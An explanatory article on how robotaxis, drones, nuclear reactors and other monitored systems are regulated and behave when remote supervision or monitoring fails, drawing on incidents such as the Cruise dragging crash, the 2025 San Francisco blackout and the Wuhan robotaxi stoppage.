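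The UN text is vaguer about the remote link. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. The submitter counted 19 references to remote functions in the UN text, which defines only "remote termination". Without separate definitions, a manufacturer and an approval authority may disagree about what a car has lost when its link fails. The drafters plan at least two more rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts.

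The UN rules also rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, than on fixed tests. Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. An authority therefore has to judge, for example, whether a ten-second wait before stopping is reasonable for a particular car on particular roads. This approach suits a technology with many designs, but it requires assessors who can find weaknesses in a manufacturer's argument.

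The European Commission counts connectivity problems among the critical scenarios a car must be able to handle. If losing the link is foreseeable, the car must therefore keep driving safely without it, at least until it can stop. As with ships, whether the car has to stop depends on its operating limits, which may require a working link, but for cars the manufacturer sets those limits. Two robotaxis on the same street could therefore lawfully respond differently to a lost link, and the performance requirements set no time limit for either response.

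These differences may not be easy to study from the cars' records. The Commission requires each car to record its requests to a remote operator, its failures and its minimal risk manoeuvres, with the time and position. There is no separate entry for a lost link, so investigators may have to infer it from the reason recorded for a stop or from an unanswered request.

The EU still limits most types of driverless vehicle approved under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and at that speed they can stop in about nine metres at the normal braking limit. Some rely on cameras or other sensors in the car park, so a network failure there can cut off information they need even when everything on board works. The manufacturer must make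 sure this outside information is available and secure while the car is driving.

California's Vehicle Code requires an automated car to alert its operator if the technology fails, and to be able to stop completely if the operator does not take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the update as the most significant since 2018. Companies must now answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link. They must also direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

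These duties give the link a purpose largely unrelated to driving. A robotaxi without a link may obey every traffic rule but be unable to receive an order to leave a street where a building is burning. A company that lets its cars continue without a link therefore needs another way to get instructions to them, such as giving firefighters access to the manual override. The California Legislature's *AB1777* set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for the voice equipment inside the cars.

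California also differs from the EU by setting licensing and training standards for remote drivers. It now allows automated lorries too, which have fewer places to stop than cars. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV noted that police may send a lorry on a detour outside its operational design domain, where it may have to enter a minimal risk condition. A 20-metre lorry that stops at the entrance to a detour blocks the traffic behind it, so its operator should arrange for a driver to collect it.

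The US has no equivalent set of binding federal rules. The national road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On a San Francisco street at night, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again with her still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

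The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for Cruise, which published the review in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of the lane after that kind of crash if it could still drive. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian. Her legs were visible in one of its side cameras throughout, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because of an abnormal wheel reading, not because it detected the woman beneath it.

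The car had a blind area under its own body and acted as if that area were empty. A check for silent or frozen sensors would have found nothing, because none had failed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Pulling over is often right after a minor crash, because a stationary car in a live lane endangers other people. The mistake was to apply that general rule when the car could no longer locate someone it had just been tracking. At the costs used earlier for a blind corner (£20 per hour of delay and £300,000 per collision), holding up 100 people for ten minutes is worthwhile if moving has more than about a one in 900 chance of hurting someone. The chance is far higher when a pedestrian disappears from the car's tracking at the moment of an impact.

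Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay still after certain collisions. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

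The European Commission's rules might not have prevented the second movement. After an accident, a car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it may not resume normal operation until its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that it is safe. Read literally, the rules let the car pull over without that confirmation, because pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre rather than normal operation. Self-checks alone might not have helped either, because the car had misclassified the crash. A stricter rule would keep a car still after any impact until it, or a person looking through its cameras, had located everyone who was nearby just before the impact. The rule would need exceptions for cases such as a car on fire or on a railway line.

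### What drones do when they lose the link

A drone must use energy to stay in the air, so its programmed response to a lost link has a time limit. Designers or pilots usually choose from four responses before the flight.

| Response | When it works | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A brief interruption in calm air | The battery is low, or another aircraft needs the airspace |
| Return to the launch point | A clear path and enough battery | A crane stands in the way, or the launch point was a boat that has moved |
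| Continue the planned flight | A route that needs no further commands | Conditions have changed, for example because a rescue helicopter has arrived |
| Land immediately | An empty field below | Water, traffic or a crowd below |

A drone that flies out with a tailwind may take much longer to return. Suppose it flies at 12 metres per second through the air and has enough battery for 15 minutes. With a tailwind of five metres per second, it covers 5.1 kilometres in the first five minutes. Flying back against the same wind, it travels at only seven metres per second over the ground and needs just over 12 minutes. It has ten minutes of battery left, so it comes down about 900 metres short. The drone should have turned back, or chosen a nearer landing site, while it still had enough energy.

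Many drones therefore combine these responses. They hover for a few seconds in case the link returns, climb above local obstacles, fly back, and land early if the battery runs low. But to fly back, a drone needs to know its position, usually from satellite signals. If interference blocks both those signals and the radio link, the drone may only be able to land or drift with the wind.

US rules leave much of this choice to the pilot. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, which covers small drones, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. The pilot must check the control link before take-off and make sure the drone will not unduly endanger anyone if the pilot loses control of it. Part 107 does not specify whether the drone should hover, return or land if the link fails. European product rules go a little further and require several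 classes of small drone to have a reliable, predictable way to recover the link or end the flight.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, so that companies would not need to apply for individual waivers. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Staff would supervise largely automated flights instead of steering the drones, so losing the link would be more like losing remote assistance than losing a remote driver. The drone would still have to avoid crewed aircraft without help, because nobody on the ground can see them coming.

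### A lost-link plan that needed an engine

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The pilot's console had locked up, so he transferred control to a second console beside it. The checklist required him to match the control positions on the two consoles first, but he did not. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped.

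The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone restored contact. The drone could not climb because its engine had stopped. It kept descending until the terrain blocked the radio signal, and the crew could not regain contact. Nobody was hurt.

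The decision to cut the link would have been reasonable if the link or the console had been the only problem. But the lost-link procedure was designed for a working aircraft, and cutting the link also removed any chance of restarting the engine from the ground. A better procedure would have the drone check whether it can climb and, if it cannot, glide towards a site its operators had chosen in advance. The crew also needed a clear engine-failure warning on the second console, since they had already lost the use of the first.

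### Stopping a vehicle on purpose

If a machine stops when it loses a signal, anyone who can block the signal can stop it. The cheapest documented method is to put a traffic cone on the car's bonnet. Activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel did this to Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in July 2023, and the cars stood still until somebody removed the cones. Waymo called this vandalism and said it would report interference to the police.

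An attacker can stop a car faster than staff can release it. If one person stops a car every two minutes and staff need 20 minutes to reach and release each one, ten cars will be stopped at any time. A remote operator who can see the cone may be able to ask a passenger or passer-by to remove it, which shortens the delay. Telling the car to ignore the obstruction would be a poor solution, because the same instruction could make it drive forward with a person on the bonnet.

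Attackers can also interfere with sensors from a distance. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Jonathan Petit and colleagues used inexpensive equipment to blind a vehicle camera with light and to make a lidar register objects that did not exist. They tested individual sensors rather than attacking cars in traffic. Cross-checks with radar and cameras may prevent a collision, but the attack may still delay the car by forcing it to slow down.

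Drones can also lose their satellite positioning. At a light show over Hong Kong's harbour in October 2018, 46 drones fell, and the organisers blamed jamming of the positioning signals. Landing at once is sensible over an empty field, but over a harbour it destroys the drones, and over spectators it could injure people. Drones with motion sensors can estimate their position for a short time without satellites, perhaps long enough to reach a safer place to land.

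If a jammer blocks a car's link to its operator, there is good reason for the car not to stop immediately. Suppose the jammer covers 200 metres of road. A robotaxi at 30 km/h drives through that stretch in 24 seconds. If it stops after five seconds without a signal, it will be inside the jammed area, where it cannot call for help and may never receive permission to leave. If it is allowed to continue for 30 seconds on its own sensors, it gets through and reports the jamming. A remotely driven car cannot do this, because nobody can steer it without the link.

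Some ways of stopping a driverless car must be available to everyone. The European Commission requires a control that lets passengers request a stop, and a robotaxi must brake for anyone who steps in front of it. In San Francisco in 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside, who could not drive away. It was right that the car did not push through them. The passenger needed a quick connection to someone who could call the police, so the remote link protected her from the danger created by the safe stop.

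## What happens when one failure leaves a whole fleet unsupervised?

The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually depend on the same remote team, mobile networks and software, so one failure can leave several hundred cars unsupervised. A single car that loses its supervisor may block one lane, but several hundred may stop in different places within an hour, and the company will not have enough staff to collect them. Tests on a single car cannot reveal this kind of common-cause failure.

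### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses, and waits at the junction until it receives an answer.

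Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by 12:00, and for several hours the cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 15:00 the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 17:00 the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55 and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. Hoodline's *Waymos Froze During the SF Blackout* (2025) puts the suspension at 19:21, but the formal filing is probably more reliable.

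Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, described an earlier start to the trouble, telling a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's management himself. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the city had trouble reporting blocked roads when it most needed to.

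SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

SFCTA also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is the number of stops. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city. Its filing lists 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between 12:00 and 23:00, and 1,593 stops, or about 1.9 per car. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, and under the regulator's definition the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the rest, which fits the hearing's figure of at least 63 retrievals. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked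 out of the way.

Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary ones, such as a car waiting at a congested merge, so the total overstates how many cars stood at dark signals. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would have more capacity. It had at first withheld even the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and released it three weeks later.

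### Did the cars lose their link?

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. In its filing, Waymo blames slow answers and does not mention mobile service.

More than 1,500 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, without a retrieval, which supports Waymo's explanation. If the car needed an answer each time, it must have had a working link at some point during each stop. This is not proof, since Waymo notes that nobody can be certain from the records that a car needed the help it received. A weak signal could also have slowed the answers. The timing does not settle the matter either, because phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours, so coverage could also have worsened in the evening. The published evidence best fits an overloaded remote team, with poor mobile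 service possibly making the delays worse.

### How a queue can stop half a fleet

A hypothetical fleet, whose numbers are not estimates of Waymo's, has 800 cars and 20 remote assistants. Each assistant takes one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 200 minutes of driving. The fleet therefore produces four requests a minute, and about four cars are stopped waiting for help at any moment.

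During a blackout, each car sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 40 requests arrive every minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The number of waiting cars grows, but waiting cars send no new requests, so it levels off at 400, half the fleet. The other 400 cars send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle, and each waiting car waits about 20 minutes for its answer.

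More generally, if each car drives for D minutes between requests, staff working at capacity can keep only 20 × D cars moving, and the rest stand still.

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | About 4 | About 1 minute |
| 50 minutes | About 16 | About 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | About 200 | About 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | About 400 | About 20 minutes |
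| 10 minutes | About 600 | About 30 minutes |

The staff reach their limit when each car requests help once every 40 minutes. Requests can therefore rise to four times the normal rate with hardly any visible effect, but a further increase of two-thirds leaves 200 cars stopped. This could explain why Waymo's service appeared to cope for several hours and then deteriorated quickly.

In the example, the number of standing cars t minutes after the surge begins is roughly

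400 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

About 88 cars are stationary after five minutes, and about 374 after 55 minutes. Waymo suspended its service around 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

Once the staff are overloaded, only 400 cars can move, however many the company sends out. If it parks the other 400 at the kerb, passengers have the same number of moving cars and the junctions stay mostly clear. The company would be wise to park somewhat more than 400, because requests arrive unevenly.

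### Asking less and stopping sooner

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

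The queue example supports him on the timing. The division between software and management is less clear, though, because an engineer has to decide when a car should ask for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. If each car sends a request every 20 minutes, 50 cars produce 2.5 requests a minute, which three assistants could handle. With 800 cars, the same rule produces 40 requests a minute, and the cars waiting for answers can block streets across a city.

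Waymo's representatives said the company had not stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. But a company can refuse new bookings while it completes the trips already under way. It can also base that decision on the measured length of its own queue instead of a utility's forecast. In the example, a rule to stop taking bookings when the average wait exceeds three minutes would take effect after about three minutes, with some 60 cars stopped.

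Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there no longer need to send a request about every dark signal, according to Wang's (2026) report from the hearing, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for every stop, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary. In the hypothetical fleet, either halving the requests or doubling the staff would clear most of the queue, but halving the requests would cost much less.

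Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks while conditions at junctions are unusual. Police officers were directing traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against the officer's signal. Cars would be safer if they skipped the request only when they see an ordinary dark signal, and still sent it when somebody is standing in the road. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, which could test whether cars make that distinction.

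Some requests also matter more than others. Waymo told the hearing that it now has a form of triage for operational problems. In the example, a car blocking a fire station would wait 20 minutes in the ordinary queue but about a minute at the front. However, the company has to know which car is blocking the station, and it may learn this from a firefighter on the phone. The hotline therefore needs staff who don't also handle the cars' requests. California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer such calls.

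### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on a Tuesday evening, according to preliminary police findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Other counts range from about 80 to about 200. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, which had hundreds of cars in the city.

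Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. Their doors opened, but passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although several accounts mention rear-end collisions. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger called customer service and then got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

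The police called it a "system malfunction", which has two competing explanations. A commentary on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy. An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and a professor at Tongji University also thought a communication breakdown likely. But NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. In early September Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections.

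Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cars lost their connection, they needed a second link or permission to drive on to a safer place. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to manage on their own when communication or remote assistance fails. But if engineers sent the order, the link was working, and a second one would have carried the same order. Baidu would then need to limit how many cars one command can reach. It could send a new command to one parked car, then to ten, and later to the whole fleet. The cars could also be programmed to reject a routine order to stop in a fast lane.

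According to Bloomberg's sources, China's regulators suspended new robotaxi permits after the incident, a move that also affected companies whose cars had kept running. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's outer districts in August, after four months.

### Newark, 28 April 2025

Air traffic control has a longer history of planning for lost supervision. On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft to and from Newark airport lost their radar and radio for about 90 seconds. Both systems relied on telecommunications lines, so the controllers could neither see the aircraft nor warn them. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels about 11.6 kilometres in 90 seconds.

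The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not stop the aircraft already in the air, so it held other flights to Newark on the ground at other airports. This limited how many aircraft the controllers would have to handle when their screens came back. Waymo could have done much the same by refusing new bookings at 17:00, and its task was easier because its cars can park.

The aircraft also had protections that did not depend on Philadelphia. Each had pilots on board, and airliners have a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals directly with nearby aircraft. If two get too close, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Under US rules, pilots who lose radio contact in cloud generally keep to their last assigned route, so controllers can predict where they are going.

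A robotaxi with working sensors can also avoid collisions without its remote team. The cars in San Francisco could do this, but they needed permission to cross and had no published rule for what to do if no answer came. A car could, for example, treat a request as expired after two minutes, turn right if the way is clear, and look for a legal place to park. If every company used the same rule, police and firefighters could plan around it.

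### Staff and links that survive the same event

The invented fleet would need about 40 assistants during the blackout, but on a normal day only four are busy at any moment. Paying for 40 around the clock would be expensive, so a company might keep 20 on duty and 20 more on call. If the on-call staff take 30 minutes to start work, about 311 cars will be stopped by then. The extra staff can help the service recover, but early suspension is still necessary to prevent the jam.

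Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Local knowledge is useful, but a blackout or earthquake in San Francisco would not cut the power in Michigan or keep the staff there from getting to work.

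Spreading staff across three sites helps only if the cars can reach them. Suppose a car can use two mobile networks, and the masts of both have four hours of battery power. In an eight-hour blackout, both networks fail at about the same time, and the car has no link for the last four hours. A second network protects against a fault at one phone company, but not against a power cut that affects both. A satellite link with a ground station outside the region would not depend on the local power supply, though tall buildings can block its signal. The FAA's plans after the Newark failure included three additional data lines, fibre in place of copper and a temporary backup system in Philadelphia. The extra lines help more if they follow separate routes, because one excavator can cut every cable in the same trench.

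The same failure can affect the depot where cars go to wait. The blackout that darkened the traffic signals also cut power to Waymo's facilities, and several hundred cars heading for one depot would meet the same congested junctions. A company can prepare by storing in each car a list of legal parking places near its usual routes, which the car can use without a link.

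## How long may a plant keep running with a monitor out of service?

Many plants may keep running for a limited time while staff repair a broken monitor. A nuclear reactor or an oil refinery takes hours to shut down, and equipment may fail or staff may make mistakes during the shutdown. A robotaxi that loses a vital sensor, by contrast, can usually park within minutes. A coal-cutting machine can stop safely at once, so it must do so when its methane monitor fails.

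### What a 72-hour outage adds

Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure happens at a plant once in ten years on average, and a monitor catches 99% of these events in time. An uncaught event then happens once in 1,000 years on average, a risk of 0.001 a year. If the monitor is out of service for 72 hours, or 0.0082 years, the chance of a dangerous event during the outage is 0.1 × 0.0082, or 0.00082. The working monitor would have caught 99% of these events, so the outage adds a risk of about 0.0008, as much as the plant normally accumulates in about ten months.

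More generally, let f be the number of dangerous events a year, c the share the monitor catches and t the length of the outage in years. The added risk is

f × c × t.

In normal running, risk builds up at f × (1 − c) a year, so the outage adds as much risk as t × c ÷ (1 − c) of normal running. Three days without a 99% monitor add as much risk as 297 days with it. The equivalent is 27 days for a 90% monitor and just over eight years for a 99.9% monitor. The added risk itself is nearly the same for all three, between 0.0007 and 0.0008. The equivalent time varies so much because a plant with a better monitor has less risk in normal running.

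The added risk also grows steadily the longer the monitor is out. One hour without the 99% monitor adds about one chance in 88,000 of an uncaught event, and a year without it adds nearly one in ten.

### Shutting down has its own risks

During a shutdown, temperatures and pressures change, and staff operate valves and pumps that they rarely touch. A reactor also keeps producing heat, which pumps must carry away. Restarting the plant has similar risks.

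Suppose one shutdown and restart of the example plant has a one in 2,500 chance of causing an equally bad accident. Running without the monitor for about 35 hours adds the same risk. Staff should therefore keep the plant running if they know the repair will take 20 hours, but shut down at once if they know it will take a week.

A time limit helps because staff often don't know how long a repair will take. If they run the plant for up to 35 hours and then shut it down if the monitor is still out, the added risk is at most about twice that of the best choice in hindsight. The worst case is a repair that takes longer than 35 hours, because the plant then faces the risks of both the outage and the shutdown. By the same reasoning, a 72-hour limit suits a plant where a shutdown has about a one in 1,200 chance of causing the accident.

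### Time limits at nuclear reactors

Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model versions that each plant adapts. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, last revised in 2021, covers one common family of reactors.

These reactors measure each important quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, through several channels, each made up of a sensor and the electronics that compare its reading with a limit. If one channel fails, staff usually have 72 hours to put it in the tripped position, in which it constantly signals danger. The reactor may then keep running with no deadline for the repair. If staff miss the 72-hour deadline, they have another six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, where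 the nuclear reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot.

The limits are shorter for some other failures. Staff have 48 hours to repair one of the two channels for shutting down the reactor by hand, and 24 hours to repair one of the two sets of automatic shutdown logic. If both of the detectors that measure the faint neutron signal during startup fail, staff must immediately open the breakers that release the control rods into the core. For combinations of failures that have no rule of their own, a general rule requires staff to begin the shutdown within one hour, reach hot standby within seven hours and cold shutdown within 37.

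In one case, staff may respond to a failed monitor by raising the reactor's power. Two intermediate-range detectors cover the range between startup and about 10% of full power. If one fails, staff have 24 hours to move the power below or above that range, where other detectors can monitor it. If both fail, staff must immediately stop anything that could raise the power, and bring it below the range within two hours.

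Some of the rules also require extra precautions while a monitor is out of service. If one of the four detectors that measure high power fails, staff must trip its channel and either hold the reactor at or below 75% of full power or use movable detectors inside the core to check every 12 hours that the power is evenly spread.

The rules are stricter for a reactor that is already shut down. Staff may not normally start it with required equipment out of service unless the rules would let it run that way indefinitely or staff have assessed the risk and found it acceptable. This makes sense because a reactor that stays shut down avoids the risks of another shutdown.

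### Voting among channels

With a single channel, one faulty sensor could shut down the reactor needlessly or fail to shut it down when necessary. Designers therefore use voting systems, such as two-out-of-three, in which the reactor shuts down when at least two of three channels signal danger.

If one of the three channels fails, staff can trip it or bypass it. A tripped channel always votes for shutdown, so a signal from either of the other two is enough to cause a shutdown (one-out-of-two). A bypassed channel has no vote, so both of the others must signal (two-out-of-two). A channel that fails silently has the same effect as a bypassed one until staff act.

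Let p be the chance that a working channel misses a real danger, and assume that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-three system misses the danger if at least two channels miss it, so the probability is 3p² − 2p³. If staff trip one channel, the probability becomes p². If they bypass it instead, the probability becomes 2p − p². Now let q be the chance that a working channel sends a false signal during a given month, and assume that the signal lasts until the end of the month. The chance of a false shutdown that month is 3q² − 2q³ with all three channels working, 2q − q² with one tripped, and q² with one bypassed.

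With both p and q at 1%, the results are as follows. The table includes systems with four channels, of which two must agree.

| Arrangement | Missed danger | False shutdown in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three channels, all working | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Three channels, one tripped | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Three channels, one bypassed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four channels, all working | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
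| Four channels, one tripped | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 34 |
| Four channels, one bypassed | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

Tripping a channel makes a missed danger less likely than when every channel worked, so the reactor may then run without a deadline. But it also makes a false shutdown much more likely, so it is reasonable to give staff 72 hours to repair the channel before tripping it. During that time, a three-channel system is in its weakest arrangement if the faulty channel cannot send a trip signal.

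Certain channels that measure pressure inside the containment building are an exception, and staff must bypass a failed one within 72 hours instead of tripping it. These channels start sprays that would soak the equipment in the building, so a false signal is unusually harmful. There are normally four channels, and with one bypassed, any two of the remaining three can still start the sprays.

If one channel of three is already in the tripped position, a test signal in a second channel shuts down the reactor. The NRC therefore allows staff to bypass the failed channel for up to 12 hours while they test the others.

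All these probabilities depend on the channels failing independently. If one wrong calibration procedure affects every channel on one demand in 1,000, the chance of a missed danger is at least one in 1,000, however the channels vote.

### Risk limits for longer outages

A plant may apply to the NRC for a longer time limit. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced updated guidance on using risk calculations to justify changes to time limits and test intervals. The main measure is how much one outage adds to the chance of reactor core damage. NRC staff generally regard an increase of less than one in a million as small.

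If a failed channel raises the rate of core damage by one in 10,000 a year, the added probability of core damage reaches one in a million after a hundredth of a year, or about 88 hours. If the failure raises the rate by ten times as much, the added probability reaches that level in less than nine hours.

Some plants are allowed to calculate their own time limits as conditions change. They may keep running until the added chance of core damage reaches about one in 100,000, but never for more than 30 days. For the first channel in the example, the calculation gives 36 days, so the 30-day cap applies. For the more important channel, it gives about 88 hours.

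The calculation must account for other equipment that is out of service. If staff plan to take a pump out of service, they must recalculate the limit first. If the pump fails unexpectedly, they have 12 hours to recalculate, or less if the equipment's ordinary time limit is shorter. If the original limit was 20 days and a pump failure on day six reduces it to five, the time has already run out and staff must start the shutdown sequence.

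### When a control room loses its displays

If a plant loses a whole set of displays, staff also have to decide when to declare an emergency and call in extra people. US reactors use four emergency levels, starting with the "unusual event" and then the "alert". Under the older industry guidance, staff declared an unusual event if they unexpectedly lost important control-room indications for 15 minutes or longer.

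The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, dropped this rule in a revision that NEI (2024) summarised. It argued that plants have procedures for a loss of monitoring and can arrange compensating measures without activating an emergency plan. Staff still declare an alert if the loss lasts 15 minutes and either the reactor has shut down, automatically or by hand, or its emergency cooling has started. In those situations many readings change quickly, and operators most need to see them.

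The revision also removed three disturbances, including a sudden drop in electrical load, from the conditions for an alert. NEI considered them too minor and pointed out that staff might have to search computer logs to establish when a disturbance began. That search could take too long for the rule to be useful in an emergency.

The revision added a backup rule for earthquakes. If the instruments that measure shaking are out of service, staff can declare an unusual event when people in the control room feel an earthquake and the manager in charge confirms it by some other means.

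The NRC endorsed the revision in September 2025, in *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). Its guides are not binding, and plants switch to the revision individually. Southern Nuclear, for example, met with the NRC in June 2025 to discuss its own change, according to the agency's *Summary of June 5, 2025, Observation Pre-Submittal Meeting* (2025). Two reactors may therefore respond differently to the same loss of displays for some years.

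There is a reasonable case for the change, since grid control rooms have also coped well with losing their displays when staff knew the displays were down. But an early declaration would have alerted outside managers before anything else went wrong. Without one, early notice depends on the plant's own procedures for calling them.

### Fire watches

A building can stay occupied while its fire alarm is out of service, but somebody has to look for fires. Under the Life Safety Code of the US National Fire Protection Association, if a required alarm is out of service for more than four hours in any 24-hour period, the owner must notify the authorities and either evacuate the unprotected area or provide an approved fire watch until the alarm is working again. For sprinklers, the threshold is ten hours.

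A fire watch is one or more people who patrol the building, looking and smelling for fire, and who can warn the occupants and call the fire service. Suppose a patroller needs 15 seconds for each of 120 rooms. A full round takes 30 minutes, so a fire that starts at a random moment burns for 15 minutes on average before the patroller reaches it. With three patrollers, the average falls to five minutes. A smoke detector might respond in one or two minutes, so even a well-staffed watch is slower than the alarm it replaces.

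Whether to post a watch or evacuate depends on the building. Closing a theatre for an evening only costs money, but moving patients out of a hospital can be more dangerous than leaving them there with a watch.

The code counts the total time without an alarm, so an owner cannot start a new four-hour period by switching the system on for ten minutes between two three-hour outages.

### Process plants, power grids and airliners

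Chemical plants and refineries differ too much for one time limit, so IEC 61511, the international standard for their safety systems, has each company set its own maximum permitted repair time. While a safety device is faulty, the company must have compensating measures that keep the process safe. If it cannot keep the process safe, or the repair takes longer than permitted, staff must carry out a planned action, such as a shutdown.

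A company can derive the limit from the reliability it needs. If a device has one detectable failure every five years and each repair takes 72 hours, it is out of action 0.16% of the time. If the plant needs it to work 99.9% of the time, repairs have to take less than 44 hours on average. Failures that stay hidden until the next test add to the downtime, so the real limit must be shorter still, unless a compensating measure gives equal protection.

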